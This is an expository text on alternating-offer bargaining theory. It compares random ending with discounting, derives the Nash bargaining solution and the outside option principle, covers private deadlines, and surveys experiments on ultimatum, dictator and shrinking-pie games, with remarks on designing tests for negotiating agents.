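People who don't mind waiting may still want to settle early, because an opportunity may disappear. A buyer may find another house, or a court may decide a dispute before the parties settle it. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two versions of the alternating-offer game. In one, players settle because they are impatient, and in the other because negotiations may break down. Each version has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium.

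Suppose the game ends with probability ε after every refusal, and both players get nothing if it does. For players who maximize expected money, δ(1 − ε) replaces δ as the discount factor, and every step of Shaked and Sutton's proof still works. With equal discount factors, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ(1 − ε)). If players don't mind waiting, so that δ is 1, this becomes 1/(2 − ε). A 10 percent chance of ending, without discounting, has the same effect on these players as a discount factor of 0.9 without random ending.

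Random ending can thus replace discounting. If two perfectly patient players bargain with no last round and no random ending, any split can be an equilibrium. Even a small chance of random ending leaves only one equilibrium, close to an even split.

If the players differ in patience, a shared ending probability makes that difference matter less. In the example where Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.8, an ending probability of 0.1 reduces the effective factors to 0.81 and 0.72, and Ana's share falls from 0.71 to 0.67. Ana's loss from a round of delay rises from 10 to 19 percent and Ben's from 20 to 28 percent, so his loss is about one and a half times hers instead of twice.

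The replacement is exact only for players who care about expected money and who get nothing when chance ends the game.

### A worked example

*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* tests trained agents in two settings, one of which has a discount factor of 0.935, an ending probability of 0.125 and a maximum of 30 rounds. The agents negotiate over several kinds of goods and don't know what the goods are worth to each other. The calculation below uses the same three numbers for a single pie of known value.

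The effective discount factor is 0.935 × 0.875, or 0.818. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the first proposer gets 1/1.818, or 0.550. With the 30-round limit, the recursion for a known last round gives 0.549.

The next table gives the round-1 expected value of a deal that two players plan to make in a later round.

| Round of the deal | Value kept after discounting | Chance of getting there | Expected value kept |
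|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 77% | 67% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 55% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| 30 | 14% | 2% | 0.3% |

Two players who hold out until the tenth round therefore keep about 16 percent of the expected value. If there were no discounting and the game could not end by chance, they would keep all of it. In this example the ending probability reduces the value more than the discount factor does, since the game continues past nine refusals less than a third of the time.

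Discounting and random ending also limit how long a player can gain by holding out. Suppose Ana offers Ben 30 out of 100 in round 1. Ben does better by refusing if he can count on more than about 37 in round 2. But if he had to wait until round 7, even all 100 would be worth slightly less than 30 to him now. Without discounting or random ending, he could refuse 30 in every round until the last one and lose nothing, provided the offer was still available.

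An agent's refusals are more informative here than in a game with no penalty for waiting, because each one reduces the expected total by 18 percent. An agent that often refuses reasonable offers either expects to gain more than that by being tough, has misjudged the other side, or cares about something besides its own payoff. An early deal is weaker evidence of goodwill, because selfish players who understand the game would also agree at once. The study's other setting has ten rounds, no penalty for waiting and no random ending, and its researchers describe it as similar to an ultimatum game.

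### Random endings and the last round

Random ending also keeps the players from knowing in advance which round will be the last, so backward induction has no final round to start from and neither player can plan to give the other an ultimatum. If the chance of ending is 12.5 percent after every refusal, players who never agree can expect eight rounds on average. If they reach round 8, they can still expect eight more, counting that one. Each refused offer has the same chance of being the last, whether Ana or Ben made it.

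If the game has a maximum number of rounds, the players again know which round must be the last. In the game with at most 30 rounds, Ben makes the offer in round 30 and can demand everything if the players get that far. In round 1 this chance is worth very little to him, because even if the players refuse every offer, only 2 percent of games last that long, and the pie will have lost most of its value by then. The 30-round limit reduces Ana's share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

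The last mover's advantage matters again if a game gets close to the limit. In round 29 Ana can keep only 18 percent of the remaining pie when she proposes, and in round 28 Ben can keep 85 percent. Experimenters who look only at opening offers would miss this, but it would affect the few games that last that long.

The round limit matters much more when the players lose less by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.98, no random ending and at most 30 rounds, Ana gets 23 percent of the pie, compared with just over half if there were no limit.

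Drawing the number of rounds at random, as Cao and colleagues did, can still leave a last round that both players know about. Suppose a game like theirs is equally likely to have any whole number of rounds from 4 to 10, waiting does not shrink the pie, and both players know this. If they reach round 10, they know it is the last, so they can work backward from it. In round 9 there is an even chance of another round, so the proposer must offer half of the pie. Working back to round 1 in the same way, Ana, who proposes first, gets three sevenths of the pie, or about 43 percent. She would get nothing if both knew that the game had exactly ten rounds.

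The random limit therefore removes most of the last mover's advantage, but it doesn't reward a deal in the first three rounds. The random ending cannot come before round 4, so the players can settle in any of the first four rounds with the same expected result.

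## Where discounting and random ending have different effects

A random ending can affect bargaining differently from discounting. Some players dislike a gamble more than a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss, and some have money to fall back on if the talks collapse.

In 1986, Binmore and colleagues compared two reasons to settle in the alternating-offer game, impatience and fear of a breakdown. They found that as either reason becomes very weak, the equilibrium approaches a formula that Nash proposed in 1950, but the numbers that go into the formula depend on which reason applies.

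### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash described a bargaining problem using only the deals the players could make, what each gets without a deal (the disagreement point), and how much each player values every outcome, expressed as a number called a utility. He left out the offers and counteroffers. Because bargaining involves risk, he based utilities on choices between gambles. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, and a player finds 30 for sure as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing, then 30 has half the utility of 100.

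He then set out four conditions for a reasonable solution, which Osborne presents in his lecture course. The players should not choose a deal if another one would be better for both. If their positions are interchangeable, they should get the same. Measuring a player's utility on a different scale should not change the deal. And if some deals that the players would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice should stay the same. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. The players choose the deal with the largest value of

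(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities from the deal and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point.

If Ana and Ben are dividing 100, care only about money and get nothing without a deal, an even split has the largest product of their gains. Suppose instead that Ana gets 40 without a deal and Ben still gets nothing. An even split then gains her 10 and him 50, for a product of 500. A split of 60 and 40 gives 800, 70 and 30 gives 900, and 80 and 20 gives 800. The solution is 70 and 30, which gives Ana her 40 plus half of the remaining 60. Researchers also use this product, called the Nash bargaining score, to rate negotiated deals, because it is high only when a deal is both large and balanced.

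Nash wanted his formula to agree with the equilibrium of a bargaining game. In a 1953 paper he studied a game in which both players announce a demand at the same time, and both get the disagreement point if the demands add up to more than the pie. As in the ultimatum game, every division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium. But the 1989 paper by Binmore and colleagues sketches Nash's proof that a little uncertainty about which demands are compatible removes nearly all of these equilibria. The ones that still offer some chance of a deal lie close to the Nash bargaining solution.

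### Why alternating offers lead to the same formula

Suppose Ana and Ben alternate offers and don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a 10 percent chance that the game ends, in which case Ana gets 40 and Ben gets nothing. In the equilibrium Osborne gives for players who care about expected money, Ana proposes 71.6 for herself and Ben proposes 68.4 for her. She accepts 68.4 because refusing would give her a 90 percent chance of 71.6 and a 10 percent chance of 40, which is worth the same.

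Compared with a breakdown, Ana and Ben each gain 31.6 from their own proposal and 28.4 from the other's, so the product of their gains is the same for both proposals. This holds for any ending probability, because both players, when answering an offer, settle for the same fraction of what they would gain as proposer, here 90 percent.

As the ending probability falls, the two proposals move closer together. At 1 percent, they give Ana 70.2 and 69.8. Their products are always equal, so they lie on opposite sides of the split with the largest product and both approach it.

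The argument works for discounting too. Two impatient players who never agree get nothing, so the disagreement point is zero for both, and their utilities must express impatience instead of attitudes to gambles. In the earlier example with very short rounds, Ana discounts money at 5 percent a year, Ben at 10 percent, and she gets two thirds of the pie. We can describe Ben's preferences equally well by saying that he discounts at 5 percent, like Ana, but values a share at its square root. If Ana gets *x* percent of the pie, the product of their utilities is *x* times the square root of 100 − *x*. This is largest when *x* is 66.7, so the formula gives the same split. The square root describes how much Ben would give up to be paid sooner, and we can't infer his attitude to risk from it.

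### Breakdown payoffs and outside options

A breakdown payoff is what a player receives if chance ends the bargaining, while an outside option is what a player receives by choosing to leave. Many writers on negotiation call the outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The same sum can have quite different effects in these two roles.

If Ana receives her 40 when bargaining breaks down, and each refusal carries a small risk of breakdown, she gets 70 and Ben gets 30. An even split would not last, because Ana would lose 10 in a breakdown and Ben would lose 50. With a 1 percent risk, another refusal would mean an average loss of 0.1 for her and 0.5 for him, so she can hold out for more. At 70 and 30, each would lose 30 in a breakdown.

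Now suppose that the game never ends by chance, delay shrinks the pie slightly, and Ana may leave with 40 whenever she has just refused an offer. They split the pie about 50 and 50. She could threaten to leave unless Ben gives her 70, but he can ignore the threat because she would get only 40 by leaving and about 50 by staying. An option matters only if it is worth more than the player would get without it, which economists call the outside option principle. If Ana's option were worth 60, Ben would have to match it, and they would split the pie 60 and 40. If 60 were instead her breakdown payoff, he would also have to give her half of the remaining 40.

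A known last round changes the effect again. Osborne shows that in a one-round game the proposer must offer the responder exactly the value of the responder's outside option. If waiting is free, adding earlier rounds does not change this. When Ben makes the last offer, Ana gets only the 40 that her outside option is worth, and Ben keeps the remaining 60. When Ana makes the last offer, she takes all 100 and her option is irrelevant.

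The table gives Ana's share of 100 when Ben has nothing to fall back on and the loss from waiting a round is zero or very small.

| Rules | Ana's sum is 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance may end the game and pay her the sum | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Delay shrinks the pie, and she may leave with the sum | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Free waiting, Ben makes a known last offer, and she may leave with the sum | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

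An evaluator who tells an agent only that it "has an alternative worth 40" has not given it enough information to work out the right demand. Asking for 70 is sensible under the first set of rules, too high under the second and hopeless under the third.

The rules also affect how much the players gain by hurting each other. If Ana had a breakdown payoff of 40 and Ben one of 20, she would get 60 and he would get 40. Ana would gain 10 by destroying Ben's 20. If the 20 were an outside option and delay shrank the pie, she would gain nothing by destroying it. Nash studied threats to breakdown payoffs in 1953, in a game whose players begin by choosing what they will do to each other if they fail to agree. His result requires that the players be bound to carry out these threats.

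### How far the outside option principle reaches

The principle depends on when a player may leave. In the version above, Ana can leave only after hearing an offer from Ben, so he always has a last chance to keep her. The 1989 paper by Binmore and colleagues describes a variant by Shaked in which a player may leave after the other side refuses their offer. Shaked had fast markets in mind, where people make binding deals by telephone and can hang up. In this variant, Ana could say that her offer is final. The game has several equilibria, and Ben believes her in only some of them.

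Binmore and colleagues also find it "worrying" that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though from a model that is not strictly comparable. The principle is therefore a result about one natural procedure, and a test designer relying on it should specify when a player may walk away.

In wage talks, if the alternative to a deal today is a longer strike, the disagreement point should be what the workers and the firm receive while the strike lasts. A job at another company matters only if it pays more than the workers would get by bargaining. Economists often set the disagreement point at what the two sides could get elsewhere, which is usually wrong by the reasoning above.

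When players are impatient and bargaining may also break down, Binmore and colleagues set the disagreement point at what the players would get if they refused every offer until a breakdown. Suppose that a breakdown would pay Ana 40 and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and that both players discount at 5 percent a year. The breakdown would come late enough on average that the 40 is worth only 20 to her today. The Nash solution gives her that 20 plus half of the remaining 80, for a total of 60. This is halfway between the 50 she would get with discounting alone and the 70 she would get with breakdown risk alone.

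### Players who dislike risk

Breakdown payoffs are zero in this example, so the only difference between the players is their attitude to risk. Ben cares about expected money, while Ana's utility is the square root of what she receives. An even chance of 100 or nothing is worth the same to her as 25 for sure.

With a small risk of breakdown, the Nash solution maximizes √*x* × (100 − *x*), where *x* is Ana's share. This gives Ana a third of the pie, or 33.3. If they were about to split it evenly and a refusal carried a 1 percent risk of breakdown, Ana would give up about 1 to avoid that risk and Ben only 0.5, so he could press her for more. At 33.3 and 66.7, each would give up about 0.67.

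With larger risks, Ana bargains like a less patient player. If the ending probability is 10 percent, a sure 81 today is as good to her as a 90 percent chance of 100 tomorrow. So she acts as if her discount factor were 0.81, while Ben's is 0.9. As first proposer she gets 36.9, but she would get 52.6 if she cared only about expected money.

If delay shrinks the pie instead, the split is even however much Ana dislikes risk. Each round of waiting takes a known percentage off any share she might get, so she faces no gamble. Anyone who prefers more money to less would find 49.5 now as good as half of a pie that has shrunk from 100 to 99.

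Ana thus gets half the pie under discounting and a third under random endings, although she is no more generous in the second game. An observer who saw only that game could easily mistake her caution for kindness. Testing an agent in both games helps to distinguish the two, since caution should lower its demands only when chance can end the game.

Late payment falls between the two cases. If a refusal leaves the pie intact but postpones payment by a week, the effect of refusing depends on how much each player would give up to be paid sooner. The experimenter can set the length of the delay but not how much the players mind waiting.

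### What this means for a test

Random endings make results noisier than discounting does. Suppose two agents would always split 100 points evenly in round 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, each earns 40.5 every time. If the game instead has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, each earns 50 in 81 percent of games and nothing in the rest. The average is still 40.5, but a tester needs almost 400 games to bring its standard error down to 1 point.

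These agents would also fail to reach a deal in 19 percent of their games, even though they always agree when they have enough time. Testers who report an agreement rate should count games that ended at random separately from games that the players ended.

Late rounds also become rare. Even two agents that refuse every offer reach round 10 in only 39 percent of games and round 20 in 14 percent. A tester who wants to study late concessions can let every game continue and pick the ending round at random afterwards. The tester then sees the offers that an early ending would have cut off. Players who know about this arrangement and maximize expected money have the same incentives as before.

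Another difficulty arises when experimenters hide the ending rule, because participants then have to guess when the game will end. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants learned only that the experimenters would stop a game that lasted "too long". The computer stopped the game after 20 rounds. In another experiment, participants knew that something would end the game, but not that the computer had drawn a limit between 3 and 7 rounds.

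Such guesses alone can cause conflict. Suppose neither player discounts later payoffs, Ana believes the ending probability is 5 percent, Ben believes it is 20 percent, and each assumes the other agrees. If Ben proposes first, he offers Ana 44.4, thinking she will accept. She expects 51.3 in the next round, with a 95 percent chance of reaching it, so she refuses anything below 48.7. If the game continues, she offers him 48.7 and he accepts. If she had proposed first, they would have settled at once. Her refusal comes from their different beliefs, so it is little evidence of whether either player is cooperative.

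When the delay is real, a constant discount factor can fail to describe how people value later payments. Many people are present-biased, meaning they put special weight on getting something immediately. A common model reduces the value of every later payment once, then applies a constant factor for each period of delay. If the one-time reduction leaves 80 percent of the value and the weekly factor is 0.95, then 100 is worth 76 if it comes in a week and 72.2 if it comes in two. The first week of delay reduces the value by 24 percent and the second by only 5 percent, so no single discount factor describes both.

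Suppose Ana and Ben both have these preferences, and each refusal postpones payment by a week, although the offers follow within minutes. Ana proposes first. Ben would need 48.7 to accept if he had no present bias, but with it he accepts an immediate 39, and Ana keeps 61. Her own bias does not affect the result, because any payment agreed after round 1 comes later anyway. If the experimenter pays Ben a week later even for a deal in round 1, there is no immediate payment to tempt him, and he again gets 48.7. Kim and colleagues use this effect to test for present bias in bargaining. They also cite theoretical work in which players who fail to foresee their own bias may disagree forever.

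None of this arises if the pie shrinks and the experimenter pays everyone on the same day. Random endings avoid it too, although people who overweight small chances may not respond to a 10 percent risk the way the theory assumes.

### Private deadlines

In the games so far, either both players know the last round or neither does. The game changes if each player has a secret deadline. For example, a seller may need cash by the end of the month, and the buyer may have to move out of a rented flat by a date the seller doesn't know.

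*Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyzes agents in this position who are splitting a sum and can make or accept an offer at any time. The only equilibrium outcome is that both wait until the first deadline, when the agent who faces it concedes everything to the other. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players who must form beliefs about what they cannot see.

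To see why an even split fails, suppose that Ana and Ben each have a deadline somewhere in the next ten days and that neither loses anything by waiting until then. Suppose also that players with deadlines in the first five days, who have more reason to settle, propose and accept an even split. If Ben proposes one, Ana learns that his deadline is on day 5 at the latest. If her own deadline is on day 5, she will almost certainly outlast him and take everything, so she refuses. Once players with a day-5 deadline refuse, the same reasoning leads those with a day-4 deadline to refuse, and so on until nobody is willing to settle. Any offer to share reveals weakness, and an offer that the other side accepts was probably too generous.

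If both deadlines come from the same distribution, each player can expect half of the pie on average before learning their own deadline, but in every game one player takes all of it. A tester who looked only at average payoffs would see a fair result and miss that each individual deal was as unequal as possible.

Sandholm and Vulkan find that private deadlines completely override discounting and attitudes to risk in most cases, so neither affects what an agent gets. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, patience decides the split. Experimenters could tell the agents in two tests the same thing, that "the game may end at any time". If the end came at random, the agents should settle at once. If each agent instead had a private limit on its number of offers, the theory predicts that both would stay silent until the first limit, when one would give in.

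The prediction of total surrender depends on firm deadlines and on players who work through this whole chain of inference. In the model of obstinate bargainers mentioned earlier, for example, some deals come at the start. Sandholm and Vulkan also present a protocol for designers of negotiating software that yields the same outcome. Each agent has a strategy that is best whatever the other does, so it doesn't need to guess the other's plans.

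## Experiments with people on ultimatums and shrinking sums

Since the early 1980s, economists have tested the predictions for both games with real money, usually making delay costly by shrinking the sum after each refusal.

### What people offer and what they refuse

In the 1982 experiment by Güth and colleagues, 21 proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks and offered 37 percent on average. Seven of them offered exactly half, the most common choice, according to *Bargaining experiments*, a chapter of Falk's lecture slides. A week later the experimenters ran the game again with experienced players. Only two proposers split evenly, and the average offer fell to 32 percent. Responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

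Later experiments gave similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 37 papers on the ultimatum game in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40 percent of the pie on average, while responders refused 16 percent of offers. In Falk's tally of 875 games from nine samples, proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent in 71 percent of the games and less than about a fifth in fewer than 4 percent. Cooper and Dutcher reviewed a range of studies in 2011 and found that as responders gain experience, they accept high offers more often and low offers less often.

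Offers also vary with what local responders will accept. Roth and colleagues ran the game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem in 1991. After ten games, the most common offer was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but only 40 percent in Jerusalem, where responders accepted low offers most readily. Henrich and colleagues later ran the game in small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, proposers offered 26 percent on average and responders refused only one of 21 offers. The Gnau of Papua New Guinea offered 38 percent on average and refused 10 of 25.

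Students might refuse small offers only because doing so costs them little. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith tested this by raising the sum to be divided from $10 to $100. Proposers offered about the same share as before, and some responders turned down as much as $30. Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with up to $100, when the average yearly income there was $670, and responders refused low offers about as often as they did with small sums. In their review *Anomalies*, Camerer and Thaler (1995) judged the ultimatum results quite robust to changes in stakes and nationality.

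Much larger sums do change behavior. Andersen and colleagues offered people in India as much as 40 weeks' wages in an experiment published in 2011, and refusals almost disappeared. Their instructions told proposers that a responder who wanted to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, which may have encouraged low offers. But the instructions didn't reduce the amount a responder lost by refusing a given offer. Someone who dislikes a 20 percent share may refuse it when it is $2 but accept it when it is 20 percent of a year's income.

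### Generosity or fear of refusal

A proposer who offers 40 percent may be kind, or may be selfish and afraid of a refusal. Forsythe and colleagues separated these motives in 1994 with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has to take what is left. With real money, the most common gift was zero, although a noticeable group still gave about half. Gifts did not fall in this way when the money was imaginary.

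Some of the remaining generosity may be meant to impress the experimenter. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith ran a dictator game in which participants knew the experimenter could not see their individual choices. About 70 percent gave nothing, and almost nobody gave more than 30 percent. Dictator experiments show that people give less when the other player can't refuse, but they don't reliably measure how generous people are because, as Camerer and Thaler note, the results are sensitive to many details of the design.

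Bolton and Zwick used another control in 1995, the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses only their own share and the proposer keeps the rest. In the last five rounds, every proposer made the selfish offer that theory predicts. They also hid individual choices from the experimenter in an ordinary ultimatum game, and offers stayed about the same. So most of the gap between 40 percent and the selfish prediction comes from the responder's power to destroy the proposer's share. An ultimatum offer of 40 percent is weak evidence of goodwill unless the same person also gives in a dictator game.

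### Two rounds with a shrinking pie

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton thought economists had given up on game theory too quickly. In their 1985 experiment, two players divided 100 pence. If the responder refused the first offer, the sum shrank to 25 pence and the responder made the last offer. A selfish responder can get nearly all of those 25 pence by refusing, so the proposer should offer 25.

Proposers most often offered 50, and responders refused 15 percent of the offers. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton then invited the responders to play again as proposers, and this time they most often offered 25. The new proposers didn't know that nobody was playing the other role. The experimenters concluded that people who have seen the game from both sides play it as theory predicts.

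Falk summarizes three objections that critics raised. The written instructions told participants they would be doing the experimenters a favor by maximizing their own winnings. Swapping roles made a selfish offer seem fairer, because each person got a turn in the better position. And a split of 75 to 25 is much less lopsided than the 99 to 1 that theory predicts for an ultimatum, so people might accept it without being selfish.

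Güth and Tietz tested the last objection in 1988 with two-round games whose predictions were extreme. When the pie shrank to a tenth of its value, the predicted offer was 10 percent. Proposers offered 24 percent on average, and 33 percent when they played again with roles reversed and new opponents. When the pie kept nine tenths of its value, the predicted offer was 90 percent, but proposers offered an average of 30 percent the first time and 41 percent the second. With experience, average offers moved closer to an even split in both games, which took them further from the prediction in the first game.

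Proposers offered far more than theory predicts in the first game and far less in the second. Generosity alone can't explain both results, and neither can a habit of splitting evenly, because the average offers were well below half.

### Adding rounds and changing the discount factors

Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, also found that offers in a two-round game matched the theory. They then ran games with more rounds. In each game, most first players offered the whole pie that would be left in round 2.

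In a two-round game, that offer is also the theoretical prediction, so researchers need a longer game to tell which rule people are following. Suppose that $5 shrinks to $2.50 in round 2 and $1.25 in round 3. Ana would get $1.25 in round 3, so Ben would have to leave her that much in round 2 and could keep only $1.25 himself. Ana should therefore offer him $1.25 at the start, but a player who follows the rule that Neelin and colleagues observed would offer $2.50.

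Ochs and Roth (1989) gave each player their own discount factor and changed these factors one at a time. Pairs divided $30 in games of two or three rounds. Everyone played ten games against different opponents, and the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random.

In the two-round games, only the second player's discount factor should affect the opening offer. When both factors were 0.4, offers settled close to the predicted 40 percent. But when the experimenters then raised the first player's factor to 0.6, offers rose until they were statistically indistinguishable from half.

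When both discount factors were 0.6, the first player should in theory have offered 60 percent, but first players still got the larger share in their agreements. When both factors were 0.4, offers were close to the theoretical prediction, but this was probably a coincidence, because people also tend to offer about 40 percent in an ultimatum game. Adding a third round should have lowered the offers but made no clear difference, which a 2024 replication confirmed.

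### Refusing an offer and then asking for less

Ochs and Roth also looked at what players did after refusing an offer. Suppose Ana offers Ben 30 out of 100, and each round of delay reduces the value of a share to 40 percent of what it was. Ben refuses and proposes an even split. If Ana accepts, he gets half of 40, or 20, which is less than the 30 he refused. Economists call this a disadvantageous counteroffer. To get more than 30, he would have had to ask for more than three quarters of the remaining 40.

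A player who cares only about money may still refuse an offer. Ben may turn down 30 because he expects to get 35 in the next round, though he may be wrong about Ana. In a disadvantageous counteroffer, however, Ben himself proposes a split that would give him less money than he just turned down, even if Ana accepts it. A player who cared only about money and had thought about his next move would never do this.

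The table uses figures that Falk collected from four experiments. It includes the ultimatum game, where refusing any positive offer leaves the responder worse off, with nothing.

| Experiment | Opening offers | Refused | Disadvantageous share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, ultimatum game | 42 | 19% | 88% |
| Binmore, Shaked and Sutton | 81 | 15% | 75% |
| Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel | 165 | 14% | 65% |
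| Ochs and Roth | 760 | 16% | 81% |

In all four experiments, players refused between one in seven and one in five offers, and most of these refusals were followed by a counteroffer that would have given the refuser less money than the offer they had turned down. The first three research teams had disagreed about whether theory predicts behavior, but the responders in their experiments behaved similarly. Ochs and Roth reanalyzed the earlier data and suggested that people in those experiments, too, had wanted something besides money, which the experimenters had not controlled. This could explain why the teams had reached inconsistent conclusions.

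These numbers don't show why people refused offers. They may have disliked getting less than the other player, insisted on a fixed share, or not considered that the pie would shrink.

### Not looking far enough ahead

Backward induction begins with the last round, so a player who uses it needs to know the size of the last pie. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, recorded which information players looked up on a computer display during a three-round game. The average offer was $2.11, between the $1.25 that a selfish player working backward would have offered and an even split of $2.50. In their searches, players looked only a short way ahead and did not start from the last round.

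The researchers then had people bargain with computer players ("robots"). Someone who makes high offers out of concern for the other person has no reason to be generous to a program, so theories based on such concern predict offers of $1.25. People offered the robots only a little less than they offered other people.

In another treatment, the researchers taught some participants backward induction, which they learned quickly, and paired them with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.70, halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. If offers reflected only a sense of fairness, the lesson should not have lowered them. Their staying above $1.25 doesn't prove that fairness also mattered, because even a purely selfish trained player could have offered $1.70 out of worry that an untrained one would refuse $1.25.

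In *Backward Induction or Forward Reasoning?*, Berninghaus, Güth and Schosser (2012) had 248 participants play games of two, three, four and five rounds, in that order. The pie shrank after each refusal, and the game could also end at random. Before play began, each participant could pay one point to learn the size of a later pie or the chance of reaching it.

A first player who worked backward would have offered 36 out of 100 in the two-round game and about 25 in the longer ones. Average offers were between 43 and 45 in all four games. About a third of the participants offered an even split whatever the length of the game. Most of the others seem to have worked backward in the two-round game and looked just one step ahead in the three-round game. In longer games they offered an even split.

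An even split was also close to the most profitable opening offer. Responders accepted all 147 offers of exactly half and 74 of the 80 offers from 45 up to 50, which earned proposers about as much. But they accepted only 73 percent of offers from 40 up to 45. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60 if the responder accepts, and 73 percent of 60 is about 44, less than the 50 from an even split. So the participants who didn't look ahead did well, because the others cared about more than what they could earn in the remaining rounds.

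Researchers still disagree about how much practice would change this. According to Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness*, Binmore and his coauthors think that people bring rules of thumb such as "split it evenly" into the laboratory and replace them once they understand the game. Güth and Tietz held that subgame-perfect equilibrium loses its predictive power when its payoffs are socially unacceptable. Zwick and Mak call the dispute a draw and expect most settlements to fall between the theoretical solution and an even split.

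### Disliking a smaller share

In 1991 Bolton proposed that bargainers care about their own money and also about how it compares with the other player's. In his model, people dislike being behind but don't mind being ahead. A proposer of this kind makes high offers only because responders might refuse low ones. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a similar model in which people may also dislike being ahead, though no more than they dislike being behind. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's utility is

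*x* − α × (*y* − *x*) when behind, and *x* − β × (*x* − *y*) when ahead.

Here α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. For a selfish player both are zero.

In an ultimatum game over a pie of 1, both players get nothing if the responder refuses, so each has a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts a share *s* if *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) is at least zero, which requires *s* to be at least α/(1 + 2α). The smallest acceptable share is 25 percent when α = 0.5 and a third when α = 1, and it stays below half however large α is.

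The same numbers explain disadvantageous counteroffers. Suppose that Ben's α is 1 and Ana offers him 30 out of 100. She would get 40 more than he does, so he values the offer at 30 − 40, or −10. If the pie then shrinks to 40, an even split gives them 20 each, which he values at 20. He therefore prefers the even split, even though it gives him 10 less in money. He would prefer it with any α above 0.25.

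The model also explains why people accept very unequal splits in some games. In 1992 Prasnikar and Roth had nine proposers make offers at the same time to one responder, who could accept only the highest offer. Offers started at an average of $8.90 out of $10 and soon approached the full $10. A proposer who dislikes getting less than others can't make the result more equal by offering less, because another proposer will win with a higher offer.

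Experiments in which delay costs the two players different amounts gave similar results. Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990) had pairs divide 60 Israeli shekels in a game with no stated last round, in which each player's share lost a fixed fraction of its value per round. In theory, the first player should have received 91 percent when the discount factors were 0.9 for the first player and 0.5 for the second, and 18 percent when the factors were reversed. The actual splits were close to even, and the differences between the conditions went in the opposite direction from the prediction.

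Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990) ran a similar game in which each round of delay cost a fixed amount. When one player paid 0.10 shekels per round and the other paid 2.50, theory predicted that the player with the lower cost would get nearly everything, and players mostly reached that result once they had experience. Zwick and Mak explain the contrast by saying that people choose less fairness when it costs them more.

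When waiting shrinks both players' shares by a third, a player who refuses 40 out of 100 loses about 13, while the other player loses 20. In the game with fixed costs, the weaker player loses 2.50 by refusing and the stronger player loses 0.10. Refusing widens the gap between them in this game, so even someone who hates being behind has little reason to do it.

Weg and Zwick tested this idea in 1994 by letting players end a fixed-cost game with nothing for either side. Selfish players would never use this option. By their third game as first mover, low-cost players got at least 80 percent of the $20 pie in 59 percent of games without the option and in none with it. High-cost players ended only 4 of 108 games this way, but the threat made their opponents ask for less.

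Results from the best-shot game don't fit the model. In this game, two people decide in turn how much to pay toward something that benefits both, and only the larger payment counts. If the first player pays nothing, the second does best by paying for four units, which leaves the first player with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. If the second player also pays nothing, both get nothing. A responder offered 10 percent in an ultimatum game faces much the same choice, and most people would refuse. Yet in experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer and by Prasnikar and Roth, players came to accept the unequal result. Falk suggests that people react to the other player's intentions as well as to the payoffs, and declining to pay may seem less hostile than proposing to keep 90 percent.

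Camerer and Thaler report that responders refuse offers only if they know the offers are small relative to the pie. A responder who is offered $2 and doesn't know whether the pie is $4 or $20 has less reason to feel insulted. An experimenter can therefore test whether an agent cares about relative payoffs by hiding the size of the pie and seeing whether the agent refuses less often.

### Stubborn players

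Some people may demand a fixed share and refuse anything less. If Ben always insists on half, he will refuse 30 out of 100 and then ask for 20 out of 40, without comparing the two sums. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) note in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* that such disadvantageous counteroffers are what one should expect if some bargainers are obstinate in this way.

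If stubborn players exist, selfish players have a reason to copy them. If selfish players always asked for and accepted the usual share of about half, anyone who demanded 70 percent would be taken for stubborn, and a selfish opponent would give in to avoid further delay. Selfish players would therefore start to demand 70 percent too. In equilibrium, some of them do, and their opponents sometimes hold out, so deals come late.

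Heggedal and colleagues tested how stubborn players affect bargaining over a pie that shrank by 10 percent per round. In some games, participants knew that they might face a robot that always demanded 70 percent. Without stubborn players, the first proposer should get 53 percent in theory. With robots in the game, participants imitated the 70 percent demand. In other games, players could leave and receive a third of the pie, slightly more than the 30 percent the robots left them. Selfish players then have no reason to give in to a robot or to imitate one, and imitation and delay both fell sharply.

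Without robots, the option to leave did not reduce aggressive demands. Some participants kept making such demands even after many games, so the researchers concluded that a substantial share were themselves stubborn.

The option to leave also helps to separate stubbornness from a dislike of inequality. Some people chose to leave with a third of the pie when they could have had more by accepting an unequal offer. Someone who insists on half would not do this, because a third is less than half, but someone who dislikes being behind might, because leaving gives both players the same amount. The experiment therefore gives evidence of both motives. Players left so often that their total earnings were no higher than without the option.

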